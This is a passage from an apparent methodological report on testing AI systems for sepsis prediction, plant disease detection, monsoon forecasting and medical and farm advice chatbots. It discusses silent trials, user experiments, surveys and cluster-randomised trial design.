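The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

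The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If the model gives no usable warning for them, it catches only about 42% of all Michigan cases.

The share of correct alarms depends on whether the tester counts patients or alarms. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alarms. At Emory, a quarter of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 4% of the scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis. A hospital needs the per-patient figure to draw up a watch list, but a nurse who has to answer every alarm needs the per-alarm figure. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours substantially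 reduced the number of alarms, but most of those that remained were false.

Wong and colleagues also compared groups of patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other clear pattern. Location in the hospital may matter more. In Dutta and colleagues' study of the same version, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and patients are harder to tell apart.

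### Plant photographs from the laboratory and the field

Plant-disease classifiers had a similar problem with images from new sources. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained a classifier on PlantVillage, a collection of about 54,000 photographs of single leaves, mostly against plain backgrounds. Its accuracy was 99.35% on photographs held back from the same collection, but about 31% on images from other sources. Random guessing among the 38 combinations of crop and disease would have scored under 3%, so the classifier had learned something useful, but far less than its accuracy on PlantVillage suggested.

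The backgrounds may be part of the reason. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022), Noyan trained a model on eight background pixels from each photograph, and it identified the right category 49% of the time. Photographs of each disease apparently shared lighting or backdrops, and a classifier can learn these instead of the symptoms. A random split doesn't expose this shortcut because the training and test photographs have the same backdrops.

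Later field tests give a more realistic picture. Mrisho and colleagues, for example, tested the cassava app Nuru and found large differences between diseases and between phones. A developer can look for such differences by keeping whole farms, seasons and phone models out of the training data. The test photographs should include wet leaves, several leaves in one picture and plants with two diseases, since farmers will send all of these.

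### Testing monsoon forecasts on past seasons

A forecast of the monsoon's start is useful to a farmer only if it predicts rain that will keep seedlings alive. An agronomic definition therefore puts the start at the first five-day wet spell with a typical amount of rain for the area, as long as no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. To forecast this 15 days ahead, a model would have to predict rainfall 45 days ahead, which current models cannot do well.

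Masiwal and colleagues replaced the dry-spell condition with a date. They counted the first wet spell after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala in the far south. This rule removed about 74% of false starts, but it cannot recognise a real start in May.

To make the test resemble a forecaster's job, they also ran the models twice a week from early May. Starting each forecast shortly before the known date of the rains would have hidden many false alarms. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, a predicted date counted as correct if it was within three days of the real one. If a model predicted that the monsoon would start the next day and it started two weeks later, that counted as a false alarm, because a farmer who believed the forecast might have sown too early.

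In the main farming region from 2019 to 2024, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average was. Beyond 15 days, most did no better than the average. No model was best on every measure in every region.

The researchers chose models on practical grounds as well as scores. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, was among the most accurate, but it needed about 100 times as much computing as the others, so they could not quickly test it on enough years. They ruled out GraphCast because it lacked skill at forecasting several weeks ahead, and FuXi because in some years it predicted no monsoon. They could not run FuXi-S2S quickly on up-to-date weather data. That left AIFS, from the European weather centre, and Google's NeuralGCM.

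The historical average was too easy to beat. By late June, a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the monsoon has not come, but a fixed average does not account for this. Aitken and colleagues built a tougher baseline that updates the historical odds each week the rains fail to arrive. In one area still dry on 26 June, the fixed average gave a 9% chance of the monsoon starting in the next week, while the updated baseline gave 42%.

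The choice of baseline can make a forecast look much better than it is. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose the true chance of the rains starting in a given week is 42%. A baseline forecast of 9% then has an average score of about 0.35, while a forecast of 42% has an average score of about 0.24. The second forecast's error is 31% lower, but a farmer could have worked out the same forecast from past seasons and the fact that the field was still dry.

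Compared with this baseline, the AI models' forecasts alone were not good enough to send to farmers more than a week ahead. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined AIFS and NeuralGCM with the updated historical odds. They tested the combination on each year from 2000 to 2024, fitting it each time on all the other years. One week ahead, its Brier score was about 15% better than the baseline's, and a smaller advantage lasted out to four weeks.

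These results probably overstate the forecasts' accuracy a little. The AI models had been trained on data from most of the years from 2000 to 2024. They had not been trained on 1965 to 1978, but the researchers had already used those years to help choose the two models. The cleanest test is 2025, because the team publicly archived each forecast when it was made, though it covers only one unusual season. The combined forecast's Brier score that year was about 20% better than the fixed average's.

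The 2025 programme also issued some forecasts too late, a problem that tests on past seasons had not covered. In seven of the grid squares used for the forecasts, the rains that mattered for planting arrived before any forecast went out. Five more squares received a forecast one to three days too late. Aitken and colleagues left these forecasts out of their accuracy figures because the model did not cause the delays, but a late forecast does not help a farmer decide when to sow. A trial run that checked delivery as well as accuracy could have revealed the problem.

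*India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports that the University of Chicago has funding from the Gates Foundation to test forecasting models on rainy seasons and heatwaves in East and West Africa. Rainfall records there may be shorter than India's 124 years, but Aitken and colleagues found that their combined forecast lost little accuracy when they fitted its historical part on fewer years.

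### How a silent trial works

A silent trial, also called a shadow trial, runs a system on live cases while hiding its output from the people who make the decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list what such a trial can test besides accuracy, including data security, alarm thresholds and whether the system fits into a clinic's routine.

The developer first freezes the product at one version and connects it to live data. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for pathology, the study of tissue samples. Three institutions used it to test EAGLE, a model that predicts from images of tumour tissue whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. At regular intervals, the software searches for new cases, sends each image to the model once, collects the result and records any failure.

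Many failures happen outside the model. The software may overlook a patient who should be included, an image may be missing, or a result may arrive after the doctor has chosen a treatment. Testers should therefore calculate detection rates across all eligible patients. If a model detects 90% of the mutations in the images it receives, but only 80% of patients' images reach it in time, the product as a whole detects 72% of mutations.

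The output must then stay hidden from clinicians. Dutta and colleagues ran the second Epic sepsis model in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, from March to August 2024. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them on clinicians' screens or setting off alarms. The researchers had trained the model on the same hospitals' records from early 2023, and they changed nothing during the trial.

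Testing a chatbot this way requires a different arrangement because someone has to ask it questions. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a trial at Singapore General Hospital of a chatbot that advises on care before and after surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, consulting a senior doctor when necessary. They could question the chatbot only after deciding, and they then recorded whether its advice matched the senior doctor's.

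This protects the patient under discussion, but an answer about one patient may influence what a nurse does for the next. The staff also knew which advice came from the chatbot when they judged it. Independent reviewers who did not know the source would compare the advice more fairly, and they could consider whether the senior doctor was wrong.

The next step is to collect outcomes, and how they are defined can change the result. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They found 5,832 cases with the definition meant for research, 3,881 with the one for public health statistics and 2,366 with the one for hospital quality reports. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Developers should choose the main definition before they see any results, and a doctor should read a sample of the records to check that definition.

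Even a careful definition of sepsis can miss cases. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they had received antibiotics and a test for infection. If the model had correctly flagged a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed, they would have counted the alert as a false alarm.

Testers then compare the hidden output with the outcomes at several thresholds. With the research definition, a threshold score of 9 best balanced missed cases and false alarms. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. But it flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model would have found about 4,800 cases, missed about 1,000 and wrongly flagged about 37,000 patients. That is about 25 false alarms per hospital per day, even if each patient sets off only one.

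Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A nurse may be able to quickly check 25 extra patients, but giving all of them antibiotics would do harm. Dutta and colleagues found that the model had a positive net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm matters little. The hospital could also use different thresholds for different patients. Among people admitted from the emergency department, a score of 18 caught 69% of cases, and about 20% of flagged patients had sepsis.

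At the end of a silent trial, the hospital decides whether to release the system, change it or reject it. *The silent trial* describes a model that needed changing. It predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage, but its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which side was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data.

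### What published silent trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, searched articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 891, of which 75 described a silent trial. Campanella and colleagues report that the 75 came from 16 countries.

Most of the trials reported technical measures such as the AUC and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the system's output against what clinicians found in the same patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The review also found relatively little about consulting patients and staff or how people would use the system. A hospital could see a good AUC in one of these studies and still not know whether the result would have reached the doctor in time.

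Researchers also used different names for silent trials and gave different reasons for running them, which makes the results hard to compare. No formal guidelines existed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate 2026 review, also found that the methods are not standardized.

### Should silent trials be mandatory?

Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is an international group writing guidance on silent trials. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that the group would ultimately like silent trials to be a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. McCradden argues that many models fail in real settings, that a tool may work in one hospital but not another, and that a silent trial can reveal such failures at low risk to patients.

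The Epic results strongly support testing in each hospital. But Wong and colleagues found the differences between hospitals without a silent trial, so the results do not show that a hospital needs one when it could test on its own past records. The argument for silent trials is that some faults, such as the changed image format in the kidney study, appear only with new patients and live data.

One objection to silent trials is their cost, since each hospital has to connect the system to its own records and check that the connection works. Shared software such as STEP may reduce this work, but Campanella and colleagues have not yet measured by how much. A silent trial is still likely to cost less than a randomised trial, and *AI as an intervention* recommends running the silent trial first, partly because randomised trials are so expensive.

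Delay is a bigger problem for small hospitals. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need about 11 months to collect 100 cases, and its estimate of sensitivity would still have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Small hospitals could pool their results, as long as they also check that the system runs properly at each site. Requiring a minimum number of cases would be more useful than requiring a fixed number of months.

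A delay can also deprive patients of a useful system. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in deaths. Some of the 4,800 patients whom the hidden model flagged correctly might have received antibiotics sooner if doctors had seen the alarm. But about 37,000 patients avoided a false alarm, and nobody knew beforehand whether the model would work. The case for hiding the output weakens as evidence builds up, so the plan should specify when the trial will end.

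Hospitals usually run silent trials without patients' consent. The ethics board at Mass General Brigham waived consent because the risk was minimal, and Singapore General Hospital classed its chatbot study as a quality assessment that needed no ethics approval. These decisions are reasonable when the output cannot affect treatment, but the system still uses patients' private data. The kidney study found that patients did not know how the model would be used in their care. A hospital can tell patients about a trial and ask for their views without requiring each one to sign a consent form.

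Ethics boards should also decide in advance what happens if the hidden system finds something urgent. Someone outside the treatment team could review the most serious alarms and warn the doctor if a patient is in immediate danger. The trial would then not be completely silent, and the researchers would have to report those cases separately.

A silent trial is a sensible requirement for a system that can trigger or delay treatment. For software with little potential for harm, a test on local records and a short technical trial may be enough.

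### What hidden output cannot reveal

Past records and silent trials cannot show how people will respond to the output. A doctor may ignore a correct alarm after ten false ones, or trust a wrong answer because it is worded confidently. Because of these reactions, the same model could be useless in one hospital and harmful in another.

Once staff can see a model's output, it can also change the data used to judge the model. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study were already showing the new model's alarms to staff. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a test for infection. Both were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the model can appear to have been right. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals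 relied on the alarms for patient care.

Hiding the output avoids this problem, but treatment can still distort the results. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient will get worse without treatment, but the doctors notice the danger themselves and treat the patient in time. The records then show that the patient stayed stable, so the prediction counts as a false alarm.

A weather forecast can likewise be accurate without helping farmers. A test on past monsoons cannot show whether a farmer will understand a 42% chance of rain or be able to get seed in time to act on the forecast. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* (2025) explains that, in the 2025 programme, the organisation led separate work to design the messages and test them with farmers.

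### Silent testing on farms

Farm forecasts and disease detectors are well suited to silent testing. A forecast doesn't affect when the rains arrive, so a developer can store forecasts for a season and compare them with rain gauge readings afterwards. For a disease detector, extension officers could photograph plants on their normal visits and send leaf samples to a laboratory. They would write down their own diagnosis before seeing the app's.

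Advice is harder to test in a silent trial. If a chatbot recommends one fertiliser dose and the farmer, who doesn't see the recommendation, applies another, the harvest shows only how well the farmer's dose worked. Testers can compare the chatbot's advice with agronomists' recommendations, but they cannot observe the yield that the chatbot's dose would have produced. The test of the Singapore hospital's chatbot has the same limitation, since patients received the treatment that staff had already chosen.

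The nearest equivalent to a silent trial is to have agronomists check the system's draft answers before any farmer receives them. The workshops in Ghana where extension officers reviewed Li and colleagues' drafts came close to this. The workshops were not a full silent trial because the officers started from the drafts instead of first deciding what they would advise, so they could easily overlook a missing safety step.

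There is less of this evidence in farming than in medicine, where the *Nature Health* review alone found 75 silent trials. A farm advice service could adapt the Singapore method. Its agronomists would answer farmers as usual while the chatbot drafted answers to the same questions, and other agronomists would then mark both sets without knowing which was which. The trial should cover a whole season, from land preparation to storage, because a chatbot that gives good advice on sowing may give dangerous advice on spraying a few weeks later.

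## Experiments with patients, clinicians and farmers

A system that answers well when tested on its own may still do little to help the people who use it. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters or misread the reply, and a farmer may follow bad advice. To find out how often this happens, developers need to run experiments in which people use the system to make decisions.

### How the experiments work

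Researchers first write a set of cases, and experts agree on the right decision for each. The researchers then randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system. Both groups get the same cases, and whoever scores the answers should not know which participants had the system. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in education, health knowledge and other traits, so a large difference in their scores probably comes from the system.

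Participants without the system should be free to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or a neighbour's advice, because almost any product would look useful compared with no help at all.

Testers also run the system alone on the same cases. Suppose it gets 90% right, while people get 50% right without it and 55% with it. People are then benefiting little from the system's accuracy, so the developer needs to improve how the system and its users communicate. A higher benchmark score would not help much.

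In a crossover experiment, each participant works on some cases with the system and others without it. This cancels out differences in skill between people, so the experiment needs fewer participants. But people may learn something from the system that helps them on later cases without it, so researchers vary the order.

### The Oxford experiment with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment led by the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. It ran from August to October 2024 and used ten written cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each case, using a five-level scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions that could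 explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used its normal sources, mostly search engines and the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
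|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The chatbots did not help people choose the right level of care. About 43% of choices were right across all four groups, and the differences between the control group and the chatbot users were not statistically significant. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

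With 600 answers per group, the comparison on level of care has a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit, but not a rise from 43% to the 65% that GPT-4o achieved alone.

The gap in naming conditions may look larger than it is because one match with the doctors' list counted as success. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to match. Level of care is a fairer comparison because each answer was a single choice, and it matters more for safety. The gap in level of care was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

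The participants also were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to question the chatbot, but may be too frightened to think clearly. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because the chatbot had failed to reply. That was reasonable in a study of how people use advice, but a developer testing a finished product should count such technical failures, since a patient whose chatbot hangs gets no advice.

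### How good answers failed to reach users

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with users they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Even when a model named a relevant condition, many users left it out of their final answer.

Incomplete descriptions caused part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with a gallstones case who did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

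The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain the Australian emergency number.

Users then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A person without medical training has little basis for choosing between gallstones and indigestion, so a chatbot that lists both leaves the hardest part of the task to the user.

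### Simulated patients and real ones

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow, so developers often have an LLM play the patient. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, for example, describes one such validation of a tool that advises patients on their symptoms.

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients could have predicted their results. They gave GPT-4o each case, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the figures for real people.

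The simulated patients were also too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Real people vary much more in what they mention and what they believe.

Simulated patients were also a weak guide to which cases cause trouble for real people. For level of care, the regression coefficients between simulated and real scores were between 0.20 and 0.33. At 0.33, if simulated patients score 10 points higher on one case than on another, real people score only about 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten cases per model.

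Scores on exam questions did not predict the results either. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several instances a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching case correctly.

Simulated patients are a cheap way to find obvious faults, such as a chatbot that never asks about chest pain. A newer model might play a patient more realistically than GPT-4o did. But developers should check the simulation against real people before using it to estimate how often a product will fail.

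### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the Oxford experiment are now old, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

Newer chatbots ask more questions, which is probably an improvement. Bean told The Star that chatbots should gather information as doctors do, instead of relying on users to write a perfect question. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version.

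Doctors have long known how much questioning patients contributes to diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. The 2026 paper proposes testing whether a model asks key questions before advising, corrects a patient's unsafe plan and leaves a useful summary for the clinician who takes over.

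*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training causes the problem. LLMs learn to continue a text and to give answers that people like, and neither teaches them to notice a missing fact. OpenAI's figure suggests that developers can change this behaviour. But asking users more questions would fix only the first loss in the Oxford experiment, because users would still have to recognise the right answer and act on it.

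### Physicians working with a strong model

Better evidence about a recent model comes from doctors. Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM benchmark, ran a randomised crossover study in April 2026 with 101 fully qualified generalist physicians in the US. Each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** internet searches and medical reference works, but no AI tools.
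- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model on the benchmark at the time with a prompt asking for a complete but concise plan.
- **Any resource:** whatever the physician chose, including chatbots and commercial clinical AI tools.

This produced 606 plans, 202 for each condition. The researchers marked them with the same rubrics and LLM grader they used for the AI systems. Each plan received an F1 score that weighted severe errors most heavily, so a plan scored well if it included the necessary actions and avoided harmful ones.

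Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Physicians with AI assistance still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

One reason is that many physicians made little use of the chatbot the researchers provided. Only 72 of the 101 sent it a message, and those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with a higher score. The gap between plans written with and without AI was larger when the researchers grouped the plans by whether physicians had actually used it, but that comparison is weaker evidence because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or used it for particular kinds of cases.

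Physicians also left out of their plans many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them in the chats. They included other appropriate actions that the chatbot had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the chatbot's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the chatbot's.

This calculation depends on the kind of error the system makes. Most of the severe errors on NOHARM are omissions, so adding actions usually raises the score. If a system mainly erred by recommending the wrong drug, accepting all its suggestions would be dangerous.

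Some of the gap between assisted physicians and AI systems may also come from the benchmark's strict marking of omissions, because busy doctors write briefly. The rubrics may fit an LLM's way of writing a plan better than a doctor's, since LLMs proposed the actions in them. Correcting for these effects could shrink the physicians' disadvantage, but it wouldn't explain why so many ignored a helpful tool.

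The participants were volunteers recruited through social media and hospital mailing lists, and 47 of them already used AI daily or often. Physicians with less interest in AI might use it even less. The study measured the quality of written plans and did not test whether patients would have been better off.

### Too little trust and too much

People can also trust a system too much, and studies disagree about whether this is more common than trusting it too little. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Those experiments mostly measured what people intended to do. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, cite evidence that patients act on an LLM's medical advice regardless of its quality.

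Farmers show the same split. According to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, many prefer advice from human experts even when an automated tool is accurate. But the trade magazine Strip-Till Farmer reports that early success had led the sesame farmer in Anhui to follow his chatbot without checking other sources.

According to TechSpot, the chatbot explained the danger of spraying the whole field only after the farmer's crop had died and he asked why. He might have saved the crop if he had asked about the risks before spraying, or if the chatbot had warned him first.

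Testers can measure how often people reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice by giving participants correct advice on most cases and deliberately wrong advice on a few. The cases must be invented, and the testers should tell participants afterwards which advice was wrong.

An improvement in average results can hide new errors. Suppose people get 50 of 100 cases right without a system and 75 with it. Bad advice from the system may still have led them to get some of the original 50 wrong. Testers should report those cases separately, since the product caused the errors.

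### When a product's safety depends on human review

Many developers argue that their product is safe because a doctor or agronomist checks its output. The physicians in the NOHARM study were poor at picking out the useful parts of an AI system's answer, which is a reason to test that claim. They were writing plans with help rather than reviewing a finished draft, but reviewers need a similar skill.

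Reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them. Suppose a system produces 90 good plans and 10 bad ones, and a reviewer corrects five of the bad plans but spoils nine of the good ones, leaving 86 good plans. The review could still be worthwhile if the five corrected plans were dangerous and the nine spoiled ones had only minor faults. The developer therefore needs to know the severity of both the errors the reviewer corrected and those the reviewer introduced.

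Wu and colleagues warn that the better a system is, the more readily people accept its rare errors. They also argue that reviewing every output will not be sustainable as AI systems produce more recommendations. But the physicians contributed appropriate actions that the model had missed, so the results do not support removing them.

A developer who relies on reviewers to catch errors should plant errors in a set of drafts and have the intended reviewers check them at normal working speed. Some drafts should leave out something necessary, such as a blood test or the interval between spraying and harvest. If the product makes a severe error in 3% of drafts and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, about 12 in every 1,000 drafts still reach the user with a severe error.

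If researchers plant errors in 3% of drafts, a realistic rate, reviewers would have to read more than 3,300 drafts to see 100 errors. Planting an error in every fifth draft is much quicker, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes will look harder than they would at work, so the test would overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

### Why satisfied farmers may still act on bad advice

In farming, surveys of users are more common than experiments. For the AIEP initiative, the survey company 60 Decibels phoned 824 farmers in Kenya and Bihar in the first half of 2025, choosing them at random from the contact lists of the five advice services. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

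The main measure was the net promoter score, which comes from asking how likely people are to recommend a service on a scale from 0 to 10:

**Net promoter score = % answering 9 or 10 − % answering 0 to 6**

The services' average score was 60. The benchmarks 60 Decibels has collected for digital farm services are 26 in Kenya, 40 in Bihar and 46 worldwide. Women gave higher scores than men. A service could score 60 even with 15% of its users unhappy, if 75% were enthusiastic.

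However, a third of farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so. Among those who had not applied the advice, half said they couldn't get the necessary inputs or couldn't afford to act.

The sample probably made the services look better than they would to a typical smallholder. About 30% of respondents had a university degree or other higher qualification, and 78% had a smartphone. Many of the people 60 Decibels phoned did not remember the service, although their numbers were on its records, so farmers who had tried a service once and forgotten it were less likely to be counted.

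Even a perfect sample would not show whether farmers had acted correctly. They can immediately tell whether an answer was quick, polite and in their own language, but not whether a dose was right. Before he sprayed, the sesame farmer would probably have counted as a satisfied user.

A separate survey of FarmerChat users has the same limitation. 60 Decibels (2025) interviewed 450 of them in Kenya in July and August 2025, and 68% said their way of farming had "very much improved". 60 Decibels' summary of FarmerChat's results also reports that 99% considered the recommendations trustworthy. Any chatbot gives some wrong answers, so trust this widespread suggests that many farmers would accept those too.

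A better survey would ask farmers to repeat the advice in their own words and say what they did, including the product, amount and date. Agronomists could compare the replies with the chatbot's records and visit some of the fields. This would separate farmers who misunderstood good advice from those who correctly followed bad advice.

### Short cycles of testing with farmers

Farmers may also fail to reach the advice. In Precision Development's app test, people tapped the text labels instead of the buttons, and good chatbot answers were no help to anyone who got stuck. Kpodo and colleagues note that hidden language options and complicated menus can also reduce farmers' trust. Accuracy scores don't measure these problems, but an observer sitting next to a farmer may notice them within minutes.

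Precision Development proposes filling what it calls the "missing middle" between technical tests and expensive trials. After the technical tests, a small group of farmers or extension workers tries the product while experts look for glaring errors in its answers. The developers fix these errors before going further.

A larger and more varied group then uses the product, and researchers follow them from when they first hear about it to when they decide whether to use it again. The researchers observe people using the product, interview them, analyse usage records and compare different versions. Some tests take place in a controlled setting so the team can try an unproven feature before farmers depend on it. The team changes the product after each round and tests it again.

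Small groups are good at exposing common problems. If a confusing button stops one user in four, a group of ten testers has a 94% chance of including someone who gets stuck. If a problem affects one user in 20, the chance is only 40%, and raising it to 92% takes about 50 testers. Testers should include older farmers, women and people who rarely use phones, because a problem that is rare overall may be common among them.

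The developers of one AIEP service, a voice and messaging assistant for Kenya and Bihar, learned of several barriers this way. Collis and colleagues list them and how the team responded.

| Barrier | Response |
|---|---|
| Farmers feared call and data charges | Told them by text message, and at the start of each call, that the service was free |
| Family members shared a phone, so messages did not reach the intended user | Sent repeated reminders |
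| Farmers did not know which number to call | Sent the number by text message and handed out printed flyers |
| People who read little struggled with text and apps | Made the voice line the main channel |

Short cycles suit a product that is still changing. Collis and colleagues point out that a rigorous trial needs a stable product, and the five services were not yet stable. But a team that measures only clicks and return visits could make bad advice easier to use, so each round should also check whether farmers make the right decision. Precision Development still considers a randomised trial or similar impact study essential before large-scale use.

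### Measuring farmers' decisions

No finished experiment appears to have measured how AI advice changes farmers' decisions. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registered a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure farming practices and decision-making, but it runs until March 2027. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes another Kenyan study, of a WhatsApp chatbot for farmers and the local businesses that serve them.

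Developers could get an earlier answer by adapting the Oxford design. They would give every farmer the same description of an invented field, covering the crop, its growth stage, the damage, the budget and the products in the local shop. They would randomly choose which farmers could use the chatbot and which would ask their usual sources. Each farmer would then choose a product, a dose and a date, and agronomists would mark the choices without knowing who had used the chatbot.

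If 40% of farmers chose correctly without the chatbot, an experiment with about 390 farmers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. The experiment could take a few weeks instead of a season. The farmers would not be spending their own money, though, so some might choose a treatment they would not buy for their own fields.

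## Trials that measure health and harvests

An experiment with written cases ends when the participant makes a decision. A trial also records what happens afterwards, such as whether the patient recovers or how much rice the farmer harvests. Because a trial exposes real people to the system, it should come after the cheaper tests. Developers can limit the risk by starting in a few clinics or villages.

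### How to set up a trial

The simplest randomised trial assigns each patient or farmer by chance to a group with the AI tool or a group without it. This can work badly for AI advice, because a clinician who uses the tool with one patient may remember its advice when treating the next patient without it. Farmers also pass tips to their neighbours. Both make the two groups more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. A cluster-randomised trial reduces this problem by assigning people together, such as all the patients of one clinician, everyone at one clinic or all the farmers in a village.

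Larger groups prevent more mixing but increase the design effect, so each person adds less information. Suppose a trial has 9,000 patients and the correlation between patients in the same group is 0.01. If researchers assign 100 clinicians with 90 patients each, the design effect is 1.89, and the trial provides as much information as about 4,800 independent patients would. If they assign 15 clinics with 600 patients each, the design effect is about 7, and the equivalent number of independent patients falls to about 1,300.

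Researchers also have to choose a main outcome. Deaths matter most but are rare in ordinary clinics, and patient satisfaction is easy to measure but is a poor guide to health. Many researchers therefore combine several kinds of bad event into one outcome, although a death then counts the same as a return visit for a lingering cough.

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results would end a trial early. Without one, repeated checks can mislead researchers. If they test for a benefit five times during a trial, each time at the usual 5% level, a useless tool has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once. Stopping rules therefore require stronger evidence to end a trial early than a single test at the end would.

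An independent reviewer should also judge whether the tool contributed to each serious adverse event, such as a death or hospital admission. In a farm trial, the equivalents are a destroyed crop or a pesticide poisoning.

### The first study of AI Consult

AI Consult checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The officer makes every decision, while AI Consult uses GPT-4o to read the patient's record in the background as the officer fills it in. It then shows green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice, or red for a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

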